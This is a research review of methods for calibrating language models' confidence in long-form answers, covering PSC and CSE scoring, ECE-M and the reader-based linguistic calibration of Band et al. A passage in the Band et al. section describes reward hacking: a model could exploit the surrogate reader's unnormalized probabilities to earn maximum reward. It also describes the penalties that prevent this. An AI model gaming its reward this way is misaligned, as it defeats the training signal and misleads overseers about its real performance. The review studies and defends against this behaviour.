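PSC assumes that agreement between samples indicates correctness, which can make its confidence too high or too low. When asked for notable mailing-list software, a model kept naming commercial services such as Mailchimp. PSC gave 7/9 confidence that the answer was perfect, but it scored 0 because the reference list had programs such as GNU Mailman. When asked about towns in Tarlac, another Philippine province, a model gave ten correct names and scored 1. Its average confidence was only 0.51, because the province has 18 towns and cities and each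 sample listed a different selection. Confidence was split among correct answers, as it was between polonium and radium in the earlier example.

The similarity measures for claims, sentences and names also count only how much of the first answer appears in the other samples, so omissions from the first answer don't lower its confidence. A short answer with one safe claim can have a similarity of 1 to every other sample, while the judge marks it down for being incomplete.

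### Three metrics

The main metric extends the expected calibration error to several scores, under the name expected correctness error with multi-class (ECE-M). It treats each score as a separate event. Among the answers given a 7/9 chance of scoring exactly 0.8, for example, about 78% should score 0.8. If h(A, s) is the confidence that answer A has score s, and Y is its actual score, the error at that score is

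ECE(s) = E |P(Y = s | h(A, s)) − h(A, s)|.

ECE-M averages these errors, weighting each score by how often it occurs:

ECE-M = Σₛ P(Y = s) × ECE(s).

The second metric is the correlation, across the dataset, between each answer's expected score according to the model, Σₛ s × P(s), and its expected score according to the judge. It shows whether the answers the model rates higher are also better.

Selective F1 tests whether the confidences help a system decide which answers to give. The user sets a minimum score τₛ, such as 0.8, and the system gives an answer only if

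P(score ≥ τₛ) ≥ τ_c,

where τ_c is a confidence threshold chosen on separate development data. Precision is the share of given answers that reach the minimum score, recall is the share of all such answers that the system gives, and selective F1 combines the two in the usual way. The minimum score was 0.4 for QAMPARI, where the models did poorly, and 0.8 for the other tasks.

### What the experiments found

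Huang and colleagues tested five models: Llama 2 13B, Llama 2 70B, Vicuna 13B, Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each model answered 500 questions from each question-answering dataset and summarized 100 articles. The table gives ECE-M (lower is better) and then correlation (higher is better), both in percent and averaged over the five models.

| Method | ASQA | QAMPARI | ELI5 | CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
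| Sentence likelihood | 28.2 / 0.7 | 27.4 / 10.9 | 29.6 / −11.9 | 77.2 / −7.5 |
| True/false self-evaluation | 32.8 / 14.2 | 25.2 / 16.8 | 30.3 / 11.7 | 78.5 / 11.2 |
| CSE | 29.0 / 16.3 | 42.8 / 21.9 | 31.2 / 26.9 | 15.2 / 19.2 |
| Average word overlap | 35.9 / 27.1 | 46.0 / 38.6 | 38.4 / 16.7 | 63.2 / 8.8 |
| PSC with word overlap | 28.8 / 27.1 | 38.4 / 38.6 | 27.1 / 16.7 | 57.1 / 8.8 |
| PSC with chosen measure | 18.3 / 46.8 | 26.2 / 39.1 | 24.9 / 24.9 | 64.5 / 15.5 |

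The two word-overlap rows give the clearest evidence for using a distribution. One averages nine similarities into a single score, and the other keeps the same nine separate. The averages are the same, so the correlations are identical, but keeping the distribution lowers ECE-M on all four tasks.

Grading on six levels is less clearly better than asking for true or false. CSE has a higher correlation than true/false self-evaluation on every task, but its ECE-M is better on only two tasks and much worse on QAMPARI.

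On ASQA, PSC beats CSE, 18.3% to 29.0%. Huang and colleagues suggest that agreement between samples is easier to measure when answers consist of facts. On CNN/DailyMail, CSE does better, with 15.2% to PSC's 64.5%, but this is probably weak evidence about which method recognizes good summaries. Their correlations are both low and fairly close, and their selective F1 scores are 90.0% for PSC and 92.0% for CSE. Nearly all the summaries scored about 0.8. A model that grades its own summaries from 0 to 5 can easily settle on 4, which equals 0.8, whereas there is no reason for 80% of one summary's sentences to reappear in another.

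The per-model ASQA results, using PSC, show why Huang and colleagues conclude that stronger models are not necessarily better calibrated. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Average score | ECE-M | Correlation | Selective F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 51.3 | 15.9 | 48.0 | 47.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 59.4 | 14.7 | 44.3 | 61.9 |
| Vicuna 13B | 50.8 | 20.1 | 58.2 | 56.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 54.9 | 14.3 | 53.2 | 65.1 |
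| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 72.6 | 26.7 | 30.5 | 76.7 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the best answers but had the worst ECE-M and correlation. It had the highest selective F1 partly because it had more good answers to select. On CNN/DailyMail with CSE, however, it had the lowest ECE-M of the five models, at 7.8%. The larger Llama 2 model had a lower correlation than the smaller one on all four tasks but a slightly better (lower) ECE-M on three, so their ranking depends on the metric. Differences of a point or two in ECE-M are hard to interpret with 500 questions per task.

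### Why always predicting zero looks respectable

Sentence likelihood uses the probability of the whole text as its confidence. For a long answer, that probability is close to zero, so the method puts almost all its confidence on a score of 0, however good the answer is. On ASQA, its selective F1 is 0 and its correlation is 0.7%, yet its ECE-M of 28.2% is slightly better than CSE's.

The reason is that ECE-M treats the scores as separate events, most of which are uncommon. Suppose the answers are spread evenly over the six scores, and a method always puts all its confidence on 0. For the score of 0, it gives a probability of 1 to something that happens a sixth of the time, an error of 5/6. For each of the other five scores, it gives a probability of 0 to something that happens a sixth of the time, an error of only 1/6. The weighted average is

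(5/6 + 5 × 1/6) / 6 = 0.278,

almost exactly the figure for ASQA. A finer scale would make the useless method look even better. With eleven evenly used scores instead of six, its ECE-M would be 0.165.

A method can even reach zero by giving every answer the dataset's overall distribution of scores, without using any information about individual answers. Ordinary ECE has the same weakness, as in the earlier example of a constant confidence of 17/30.

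On CNN/DailyMail, the zero baseline has an ECE-M of 77.2%. If almost no summary scored 0, this implies that roughly 87% of the summaries had the same score, presumably 0.8. A method that always put all its confidence on 0.8 would then have an ECE-M of about 11 to 13%, better than the 15.2% for CSE. Accepting every summary would give a selective F1 of about 93%, also slightly better than CSE. These figures are rough because the reported averages combine five models, but they suggest that CSE's good results on this task required little knowledge of which summaries were better.

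Huang and colleagues use the baseline's results to argue for reporting all three metrics. Correlation is low for a method that ignores the quality of individual answers. It also depends on the distance between scores, whereas under ECE-M, a forecast of 0.6 is no better than a forecast of 0 if the answer scores 0.8. But correlation doesn't measure whether forecasts are on the right scale, so a method that is always 0.3 too high can have a perfect correlation. Selective F1 is closest to what a user needs, though it depends heavily on how many good answers there are.

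### Attempts to improve calibration

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of Llama 2 13B on ASQA. They trained the first for self-evaluation, using 1,800 examples of answers with GPT-4's grades and explanations. They trained the second to answer questions, using 4,353 questions with reference answers. They trained the third on both sets of data.

| Training | CSE: ECE-M | CSE: correlation | PSC: ECE-M | PSC: correlation |
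|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3 | 18.1 | 15.9 | 48.0 |
| Self-evaluation | 32.4 | 13.6 | 13.6 | 46.9 |
| Answering | 26.2 | 20.0 | 14.5 | 58.9 |
| Both | 20.2 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 54.5 |

Training the model only to grade answers made its self-grading slightly worse. Huang and colleagues suggest that the task may be too complex for the limited kind of fine-tuning they used. Training on both tasks gave the lowest ECE-M for both methods and barely changed answer quality. These results come from one model on one dataset.

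Raising the same model's sampling temperature from 0.2 to 1 also improved all three metrics, while the quality of its answers first rose and then fell. A higher sampling temperature makes the model's choice of words more random, and unlike the temperature used in the scaling method described earlier, it is not fitted to labelled data. An improvement for PSC is unsurprising, because samples at a low temperature are nearly identical and so agree whether they are right or wrong.

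Some mixtures of the CSE and PSC distributions raised the correlation on ASQA but didn't similarly improve the other metrics. Giving the models documents that contained the answers raised their average scores from 51.3% to 65.8% for Llama 2 13B and from 72.6% to 75.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. ECE-M hardly changed, rising from 15.9% to 17.5% for Llama 2 13B and falling from 26.7% to 24.9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

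### Sending hard questions to a stronger model

Huang and colleagues also tried using the confidences in a cascade, a system that uses an expensive model only when a cheaper one is unlikely to be good enough. Llama 2 13B answers each question first. If the probability that its answer reaches the user's minimum score is above a threshold, the system keeps the answer. Otherwise it sends the question to GPT-4. Raising the threshold sends more questions to GPT-4, which increases the cost.

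They tested this on ASQA and QAMPARI, comparing four confidence methods with sending questions to GPT-4 at random. At a given budget, PSC generally produced the largest share of answers that reached the minimum score. CSE and true/false self-evaluation came next, at about the same level, and average word overlap did no better than random choice.

This is good evidence that PSC finds weak answers, but it doesn't really test calibration, because with a fixed budget only the ranking of the answers matters. Calibration becomes important when a user sets an absolute threshold, such as keeping only answers with at least a 90% chance of scoring 0.8.

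### What the framework takes for granted

The framework gives each text one overall score, which makes clear what a confidence refers to. But a reader who learns that the Curie paragraph is probably 60 to 80% right still doesn't know which sentences to distrust. On ASQA the score also combines accuracy, relevance and completeness, so an accurate answer with an important omission can get the same grade as a complete one with an error.

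Huang and colleagues require scores to fall into a small number of discrete levels because people tend to round their ratings, but this makes the size of ECE-M depend on the scale as well as on the model.

All the calibration results for ASQA, ELI5 and CNN/DailyMail measure agreement with GPT-4's grades, so relying on them also means trusting the grading rubric. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that capturing a shared human judgment becomes harder as tasks become more subjective. Recalibrating a language-model judge to human ratings can correct it for being too harsh, but not for putting answers in the wrong order. In *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026), recalibration reduced the errors in judges' scores but left their median rank correlation with people at 0.49. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) demonstrates that, for short answers, grading errors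 can also change which confidence method appears best.

Finally, both methods require enough compute for repeated sampling. For each question, PSC needs nine extra answers and nine comparisons, many of which use another language model. CSE needs ten gradings, though these are shorter than the answers. Even with this many samples, the probabilities move in steps of a ninth or a tenth, which adds noise to the measured error.

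### What later researchers kept and changed

The models in these experiments are now far behind the best ones, so we can infer little about current systems from the specific percentages. But some of the problems have persisted. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) reports that newer models' confidence under true/false self-assessment is often near 1 and unrelated to correctness.

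*Instance-level Performance Prediction for Long-form Generation Tasks* (Hsu, Braylan and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same ambiguity and also predicts a range of scores for each answer, but it lets the score take any value instead of using fixed levels. It also uses labelled examples to learn what a given amount of agreement between samples implies about the score, whereas PSC assumes that 80% agreement means 80% correctness. On 11 datasets, including ASQA and ELI5, the prediction error levelled off with as few as 16 labelled examples. The best measure of agreement predicted scores with a typical error of 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1.

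Hsu and colleagues' intervals were still too narrow. Intervals meant to contain the true score 95% of the time did so about 79% of the time with the best agreement measure, and at most 16% of the time when the predictions used the model's stated confidence. They attribute much of this shortfall to their choice of regression method.

They evaluate the forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) instead of an extended ECE. If F(x) is the forecast probability that the score is at most x, and s is the actual score, then

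CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ s])² dx,

where the bracket is 1 when x is at least s and 0 otherwise. This is the Brier score for the event "the score is at most x", added up over every x. It is a proper scoring rule, and it penalizes forecasts more the further they are from the actual score. Taking the score of the Basilan answer as 0.8, the PSC forecast has a CRPS of 0.005. Putting everything on 0.6 gives 0.2, and putting everything on 0 gives 0.8, so the baseline that looked respectable under ECE-M does very badly here. Like the Brier score, CRPS mixes calibration with sharpness, so it doesn't replace a measure of calibration alone. *Improving the Calibration of Confidence Scores in Text Generation* (2025) describes such measures for continuous scores as an area that needs more work, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) write in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*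 that open-ended generation still has no agreed definition of calibration.

*Fact-Level Confidence Calibration and Self-Correction* (2024) replaces the single overall score with a separate confidence for each fact in a response, and weights the facts by their relevance to the question. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) also works with individual claims.

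## Band et al. (2024): calibrating the forecasts a reader makes from the text

Someone who reads the earlier paragraph about Marie Curie to find out where she died needs to know how likely it is that she died in Paris, and an overall score for the paragraph is little help with that. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band et al., 2024) therefore calibrates the reader's forecasts instead of the text. After reading the text, the reader gives probabilities for the possible answers to a question. This turns a paragraph with many claims into a set of ordinary forecasts, which can be evaluated with existing methods such as ECE and proper scoring rules.

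Evidence suggests that readers' confidence needs separate attention. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compared models' confidence in their answers with the confidence of people who read those answers and the models' explanations. The readers' ECE was much higher than the models', and on multiple-choice questions this was mainly because readers overestimated the models' accuracy.

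### From a query to a decision

Suppose a doctor gives a model a query q asking for a clinical note about a patient, and the model writes the note z. Later the doctor faces a question x, "What condition does this patient have?", whose true answer is y. The doctor reads the note and forms a forecast f(x, z), which gives each possible answer a probability, such as 60% for condition A, 30% for B and 10% for C. The doctor then chooses the treatment with the lowest expected loss under that forecast. Band and colleagues call the forecasting function f the "reader".

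Definition 2.1 in Band et al. (2024) calls a model linguistically calibrated with respect to a reader if that reader's forecasts are calibrated over the questions and texts the reader encounters. The same paragraphs can therefore be calibrated for one reader and miscalibrated for another. The definition has three versions that differ in strictness, taken from earlier work on classifiers.

| Strength | Condition | In the example |
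|---|---|---|
| Distribution | P(Y = y given the whole forecast p) = p_y, for every answer y | When the forecast is 60/30/10, A, B and C are right 60%, 30% and 10% of the time |
| Classwise | P(Y = y given that y has probability β) = β, for every answer y | When B has a probability of 30%, B is right 30% of the time |
| Confidence | P(top answer is right given that its probability is β) = β | When the top answer has a probability of 60%, it is right 60% of the time |

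Confidence calibration is the weakest of the three, and it is the only one that Band and colleagues measure.

### Why calibrated forecasts help with decisions

Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, prove that a distribution-calibrated forecast gives a decision maker two guarantees, whatever the losses are. The first is accurate loss estimation, which means that the average loss the doctor expects equals the average loss the doctor will suffer. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) calls this property "no surprises". The second is no regret, which means that treating the forecast as true does at least as well, on average, as any other rule that uses only the forecast. This holds because patients with a 60/30/10 forecast have the three conditions at those rates, so the treatment that is best under the forecast is also best for them on average.

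If only confidence calibration holds, the guarantees cover just the choice between giving the top answer and saying "I don't know", which depends on the probability of the top answer alone. Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right one and 0.3 for "I don't know". With 60% confidence in the top answer, giving it has an expected loss of 0.4, so the doctor should say "I don't know".

Choosing a treatment may also require the probabilities of the less likely diagnoses. Patients with a forecast of 60% A, 30% B and 10% C might actually have A 60% of the time, B 10% and C 30%. The forecast passes the test for confidence calibration because the probability of A, the most likely diagnosis, is correct. But if one drug treats A and B and another treats A and C, the doctor will expect the first to work for 90% of these patients and the second for 70%, when the true figures are 70% and 90%.

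Even the full guarantees hold on average, not for individual patients, and an uninformative forecast can satisfy them. *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (2025) shows by example that the same calibrated forecast can be more useful to some decision makers than to others, even when their tasks are equally hard.

### Teaching a model to express doubt

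No large dataset records what people read, what they were later asked and what they decided, so Band and colleagues build a substitute from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions with known answers. A language model turns each question into a request of the form "Write a paragraph about...", and the reader of the resulting paragraph then has to answer the original question.

Band et al. first teach Llama 2 7B, a base model, to express degrees of confidence in a paragraph, a step they call summary distillation. For each of 10,000 requests, they sample eight paragraphs from the model and have Claude 2 summarize them in one paragraph, with confidence statements based on how often each claim appears. If six of the eight paragraphs name one book and two name another, the summary might give the first a 75% chance and the second 25%. They then fine-tune Llama on these summaries, which teaches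 it to write such a paragraph in a single attempt.

Like pairwise self-consistency, summary distillation relies on agreement between samples as a sign of correctness, so a model that repeats the same mistake in all eight paragraphs learns to state it confidently. The next step corrects this by using the true answers.

### The reward

In the second step, reinforcement learning, the model writes a paragraph, a reader forecasts the answer from it, and the model's reward is the logarithm of the probability the reader gave to the true answer:

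reward = log f(x, z)_y.

For a forecast of 60/30/10, the reward depends on which answer turns out to be true.

| True answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| The one with 60% | −0.51 |
| The one with 30% | −1.20 |
| The one with 10% | −2.30 |
| One the reader did not list | −9.21 |

If the three answers are right 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, a paragraph that leads the reader to forecast those probabilities gets an average reward of −0.90. An exaggerated paragraph that leads the reader to forecast 90%, 5% and 5% gets −1.26 on average, and one that makes the reader certain of the first answer gets −3.68. The last figure is finite only because Band and colleagues replace very small probabilities with 0.0001 before taking the logarithm. A model that can better identify the right answer can do better than −0.90, since the reward is 0 when the reader is certain of the right answer, so the reward encourages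 accuracy as well as calibrated confidence.

The log score is strictly proper, so the reward is highest when the reader's forecast equals the true distribution of answers. For a trivia question, that means complete certainty in the one right answer, which a model with gaps in its knowledge can't always provide. When the model can't tell which of several answers is right, it does best by giving each a probability that matches how often that answer tends to be right. Band and colleagues acknowledge that training on a proper score doesn't guarantee confidence calibration when the model falls short of the optimum, though in practice the model usually ends up close to calibrated.

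### A cheap stand-in for the reader

Training takes a very large number of forecasts, too many to buy from people or from a large commercial model. Band and colleagues therefore train a surrogate reader to imitate Claude's forecasts. It works in two steps:

- **Extract answers.** A model with 3 billion parameters lists the possible answers to the question that it finds in the paragraph.
- **Assign probabilities.** A fine-tuned copy of Llama 2 7B gives each listed answer a probability, based on the paragraph. All other answers get zero.

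The surrogate judges each answer separately, so its probabilities may not add up to 1. The model could exploit this. If its paragraphs led the surrogate to give three answers a probability of 1 each, the log reward would be 0, the maximum, whichever of them was right. To prevent this, Band and colleagues subtract a normalization penalty,

λ × |1 − sum of the probabilities|, with λ = 5.

Three probabilities of 1 would incur a penalty of 10, while 60/30/10 incurs none. Band et al. prove that the reward stays strictly proper if λ is greater than 1. Raising every probability by 1% adds about 0.01 to the logarithm but 0.01 × λ to the penalty, so when λ is greater than 1, the inflation always lowers the reward. They also add a constant of 5 to every reward, which makes the reward 4.49 when the 60% answer is true. The constant doesn't change which forecast is best, but they found that it reduced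 reward hacking, in which a model earns high rewards by exploiting flaws in the reward calculation.

A further penalty, the KL penalty, discourages the model from drifting too far from where it started. Without it, the model might discover strange wordings that the surrogate misreads in its favour. The penalty for a paragraph is

0.1 × log(probability under the new model / probability under the starting model).

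A paragraph that has become 1,000 times more likely costs 0.69, about as much as halving the probability of the right answer.

### What the experiments found

Band and colleagues compare their model at both stages with several baselines. The main one, Factuality RL, is Llama 2 7B trained by reinforcement learning on the same data, but with a reward for giving the right answer and none for expressing confidence. Another baseline is not fine-tuned and instead gets eight example summaries in its prompt. In most of the tests, the reader is Claude 2, instructed to ignore anything it knows about the answer. The ECE is computed from the probability the reader gives its top answer and whether that answer is right.

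Band et al. tested the models on TriviaQA and on three datasets they had not used for training: Jeopardy (quiz questions), SciQ (science exam questions) and BioASQ (biomedical questions written by experts). Each table cell gives accuracy in percent, followed by ECE.

| Model | TriviaQA | Jeopardy | SciQ | BioASQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality RL | 63.3 / 0.367 | 64.1 / 0.359 | 56.1 / 0.439 | 38.0 / 0.620 |
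| Summary examples in the prompt | 61.4 / 0.257 | 60.9 / 0.254 | 54.8 / 0.324 | 38.2 / 0.476 |
| Summary distillation | 61.0 / 0.166 | 62.5 / 0.162 | 54.9 / 0.313 | 38.5 / 0.389 |
| Distillation and reinforcement learning | 64.7 / 0.108 | 65.7 / 0.088 | 56.9 / 0.213 | 38.9 / 0.342 |
| GPT-4, ordinary examples in the prompt | 80.8 / 0.192 | 82.3 / 0.177 | 71.6 / 0.284 | 63.4 / 0.366 |
| GPT-4, summary examples in the prompt | 80.4 / 0.119 | 80.3 / 0.130 | 70.5 / 0.225 | 61.4 / 0.281 |

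The large improvement over Factuality RL is the least informative comparison. Band and colleagues set the confidence of any model that doesn't express doubt to 1, so its ECE is one minus its accuracy, and almost any sensible hedging would improve on that. The stronger evidence is that each training step lowers ECE on all four datasets, and that reinforcement learning also raises accuracy. The final model is still measurably miscalibrated. Its ECE on TriviaQA is 0.108, whereas a perfectly calibrated model would score roughly 0.01 by chance with 11,313 questions and 20 bins.

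With one paragraph per question, the trained model also does about as well as a procedure that takes much more compute. In that procedure, Band and colleagues sampled eight paragraphs for each test question and had Claude 2 summarize them. The summaries had an ECE of 0.112 and an accuracy of 63.7%. But training isn't always necessary. With eight example summaries in the prompt, GPT-4 had an ECE of 0.119. Only asking it to indicate its uncertainty gave 0.212, hardly better than the 0.220 without asking.

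ECE could in principle be low even when the confidences are useless, as in the earlier example of a model that always gives 17/30. The reliability diagrams rule this out on TriviaQA, since the confidences cover a wide range and stay close to the diagonal. Band and colleagues don't report a proper score for the test results. They reject the log score because its penalty is infinite if a reader gives the true answer a probability of zero, a problem the Brier score would have avoided.

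Calibration transfers only partly to new subjects. It is as good on Jeopardy as on TriviaQA, but the ECE doubles on SciQ and triples on BioASQ. The model answers 39% of the BioASQ questions correctly, and if all of its calibration error there is overconfidence, its average confidence was about 73%. For example, when asked which GTPases (a family of enzymes) a certain cell process requires, it gave 70% to one wrong answer, 20% to another and 10% to the right one. The improvement over the baselines also transfers, but a biomedical researcher should not treat the percentages as accurate.

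### Biographies, claim by claim

Band and colleagues also had the models write biographies of 500 people from Wikipedia, a task the models had not been trained on. Claude 2 split each biography into claims, removed subjective ones and checked the rest against Wikipedia. It also gave each claim a numerical confidence, taking percentages directly from the text and converting expressions of confidence in words with the help of a short list from a study of how people interpret them.

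| Model | Accuracy of claims | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality RL | 39.9% | 0.601 |
| Summary distillation | 44.5% | 0.301 |
| Distillation and reinforcement learning | 46.8% | 0.266 |
| GPT-4, no examples | 71.8% | 0.282 |
| GPT-4, asked to indicate uncertainty | 76.0% | 0.210 |

Band and colleagues attribute the accuracy gain from summary distillation to less precise claims, which are more often true. The higher accuracy of the two calibrated Llama models therefore doesn't necessarily reflect greater factual knowledge. For example, a biography can score higher by calling someone an engineer instead of naming their employer, but this doesn't help a reader who wants to know the employer.

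Still, these results show that some calibration extends beyond the claim a question is about. In training, the reward for each paragraph depended on a single question, so the model received no direct feedback on most of the paragraph's other claims.

### How much depends on the reader

Crowdworkers annotated three models' outputs for 1,008 TriviaQA questions, and the results resemble those with Claude as the reader. The final model had an accuracy of 60.1% and an ECE of 0.116 (95% interval 0.091 to 0.145), compared with 59.6% and 0.404 for Factuality RL. The latter ECE is almost exactly one minus the accuracy, so the workers also read unhedged paragraphs as completely confident.

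This is weaker evidence about ordinary readers than it seems, because the workers were interpreting a text rather than forecasting something they didn't know. They received the correct answer along with the question and the paragraph, and were told to interpret the text literally. They then reported the highest probability the paragraph supported for any answer, and whether that answer was correct.

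Of 117 candidate workers, 32 passed a first test, and Band and colleagues hired 15 after a second. They later removed the work of five who agreed poorly with Claude. That selection may explain some of the similarity between human and simulated results. Even so, the correlation between the remaining workers' confidences and Claude's was only 0.63 for the final model. The correlation between workers was higher, at 0.89 on a small sample.

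Agreement would probably be lower for texts with fewer percentages. Many of the final model's confidence statements are numbers, which leave little room for interpretation, but others are phrases such as "I am confident" or "fairly certain". Band and colleagues identify the ambiguity of such phrases as a problem for future work.

The word "possible" can stand for very different probabilities. In the list that Claude used for the biographies, it means 30%. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reports that people use and understand it to mean probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. People also read the same phrase as a higher probability when the event is common or its consequences are severe. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026), the average for 19 language models is about 51%, compared with 37% in a summary of earlier human studies. That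 human average is misleading because some people place the word near zero and others near 50%.

Suppose the claims a model calls "possible" are right 40% of the time. The same claims are underconfident by 10 percentage points if a reader takes "possible" to mean 30%, and overconfident by 11 if the reader takes it to mean 51%.

### Treating a phrase as a range of probabilities

Wang, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, replace the single number for each phrase with a probability distribution. The distribution reflects both the vagueness of the phrase for one person and the differences between people. "Maybe", for instance, might be Beta(2, 2), a bell-like curve centred on 0.5. Their ECE calculation then splits an answer marked "maybe" across several bins. With three equal bins, 26% of it would count in the lowest, 48% in the middle and 26% in the highest.

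This describes language more realistically, but it changes what the ECE means. Imagine a model that always says "maybe" and is right half the time, which seems the ideal use of the word. With many narrow bins, its ECE would be about 0.19, because the accuracy is 0.5 at every point of the curve, including the parts near 0 and 1. The vagueness of the word counts as miscalibration, so these figures aren't comparable with an ordinary ECE. (For the comparison of methods described below, Wang and colleagues use the mean of each distribution instead.)

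They also propose a way to recalibrate a writer's choice of words. A program calculates how much the calibration error would change if one phrase replaced another, then recommends what share of each phrase's uses to change. They applied this to 2,662 chest X-ray reports, treating CT scans of the same patients as the ground truth. Radiologists were generally underconfident when they used low-certainty words and overconfident when they used high-certainty words. For edema, the program recommended replacing "present" and "likely" with "may".

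Wang and colleagues then asked language models to express confidence in short answers, either as a probability or by choosing from 12 phrases. The phrases gave a lower ECE for all three of the larger models they tested, on both datasets. On SciQ, GPT-4o's ECE was 0.18 with probabilities and 0.07 with phrases. However, GPT-4o had supplied the distributions for the phrases, and these worked better than distributions from a survey of people. Band and colleagues define calibration by the reader's interpretation, so the same answers might be less well calibrated for a person who understands the phrases in the usual way.

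Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, found a similar mismatch. They compiled the probabilities people typically assign to 115 phrases and used them to score the hedges in models' answers. In seven of eight tests the scores helped separate right answers from wrong ones, but for GPT-4o on school mathematics problems they did worse than chance. To correct this, they learn from labelled data what each phrase indicates when a given model uses it. This helps a program that processes the answers, but a person who reads "very likely" will still take it in the ordinary sense.

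Calibrating the forecasts of human readers requires changing the text itself. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) estimate how a range of readers would interpret a whole answer, average the estimates, recalibrate the result and have a language model rewrite the answer with hedges that match it. This reduced calibration error by up to 58%. Language models again stood in for the readers, so it is unclear how far the improvement extends to people.

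### Does calibration help people decide?

The decision guarantees assume that the reader acts on the forecast alone, so Band and colleagues tell readers to ignore what they already know. A doctor who has examined the patient won't ignore the findings, and combining them with a calibrated note can lead to a forecast that is no longer calibrated, for instance if the doctor counts the same symptom twice.

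Devic, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *From Calibration to Collaboration*, argue that researchers have paid too little attention to such problems. They reviewed 40 methods for estimating language models' uncertainty and the 22 benchmarks that at least two of them used. Only six benchmarks were meaningfully connected to a task someone might want a model's help with, and none involved decisions with serious consequences. They say TriviaQA isn't one of the six because people rarely need answers to obscure trivia outside contests, where they couldn't use a model anyway.

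Devic and colleagues also question whether calibration is the right goal. They cite an experiment in which people did better with uncalibrated advice from an algorithm than with calibrated advice. Most of this evidence comes from older kinds of models that give a prediction without an explanation, so it may not apply to paragraphs. But it does show that a lower ECE is not enough to conclude that people benefit. Devic and colleagues recommend comparing people who get advice with uncertainty estimates, people who get the same advice without the estimates, and people who get no advice.

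Band and colleagues have not run that comparison. Their experiments get closer to users than measuring the model's internal probabilities would, but they measure what readers infer from a text, not what readers then do. *LACIE* (2024) provides some evidence about what readers do. It trained models to give answers that a simulated listener would accept when correct and reject when wrong. In a test with people, this training reduced the number of wrong answers they accepted by 47% without reducing the number of correct answers they accepted. The task was trivia, though, and the people had nothing at stake.

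### What the method needs from the text and the question

The text can be of any length and style, and nobody has to give it an overall score or split it into claims. But the text must address a later question whose answer someone can check. The experiments nearly always met these conditions, because the request for the paragraph contained the question. When a paragraph contained no answer, Band and colleagues counted it as wrong with a confidence of 1. Real users often ask something the writer didn't anticipate, and for an essay or a piece of advice there may be no checkable question.

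The choice of questions also affects the result, much as the way a text is split affects the result when scoring claims. The Curie paragraph contains no hedges, so a literal reader would be certain of every answer. That reader would answer six out of eight questions correctly if there were one about each detail, but only half correctly if the questions were all about her death, since the paragraph gives the right year and the wrong place. A model's reader ECE therefore depends on the questions and the reader as well as the model's paragraphs.

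The method still needs a judge to grade answers, though this is easier than grading whole paragraphs. Band and colleagues used Claude to decide whether the reader's top answer meant the same as the reference answer, with a stronger Claude model for the science and biomedical questions, where equivalent answers can look very different. Training also requires access to the model's weights, so users of a commercial model can apply only the prompting version of the method. Because each paragraph's reward comes from one question, the model learns about the paragraph's other claims only indirectly. Later methods address this by rewarding each claim.

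## Sampling many answers and grouping them by meaning

When a question has one short answer, the forecast can come from the model's own samples instead of a separate reader. Suppose a model is asked ten times where Marie Curie died. Seven replies name Paris, some in one word and some in a full sentence, and three name the French Alps. A judge, usually another language model, sorts the replies into two semantic classes. The larger class's share, 0.7, is the model's confidence in "Paris". The model is semantically calibrated if, among questions whose largest class has a share of 0.7, that class is right 70% of the time.

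Different wordings of one answer no longer compete for probability, because the share of samples that mean "Paris" estimates their combined total. (Pairwise self-consistency also relies on agreement between samples, but it measures their similarity to one chosen answer and forms no classes.)

*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) traces the grouping step to semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023. They put two answers in the same class if each entails the other, and they measure uncertainty as the entropy of the class probabilities, −Σ p log p. The entropy is zero when all the samples agree and about 0.61 when they split seven to three. It can rank answers by uncertainty, but it isn't a probability, so it can't be compared with accuracy.

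The shares also depend on the sampling temperature. At a temperature of 1, the samples follow the model's own probabilities, while lower temperatures usually raise the largest share. In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) criticize fixing the temperature by a rule of thumb. They adjust it by temperature scaling instead, and evaluate both the calibration of the classes and how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

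### Why training on tokens could calibrate meanings

Base models learn to give accurate probabilities for the next token, but it isn't obvious why this should also make the share of sampled answers with a given meaning an accurate probability that the meaning is correct. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues propose an explanation in three steps. They prove the first and support the other two with proofs of weaker claims.

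**A miscalibrated model could lower its loss.** Suppose that on questions where the largest class has a probability of 70%, it is right only 60% of the time. The model could make every wording in that class less likely by the same factor, and every other answer more likely, until the class had a probability of 60%. Its average log loss on these questions would fall by

0.6 × ln(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.3) ≈ 0.023.

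Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model's largest classes are perfectly calibrated if and only if no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss.

Pretraining minimizes log loss, so a well-trained base model should already include any easily learned adjustment that lowers this loss. This assumption is fairly weak, since the model doesn't have to be the best possible in any other respect.

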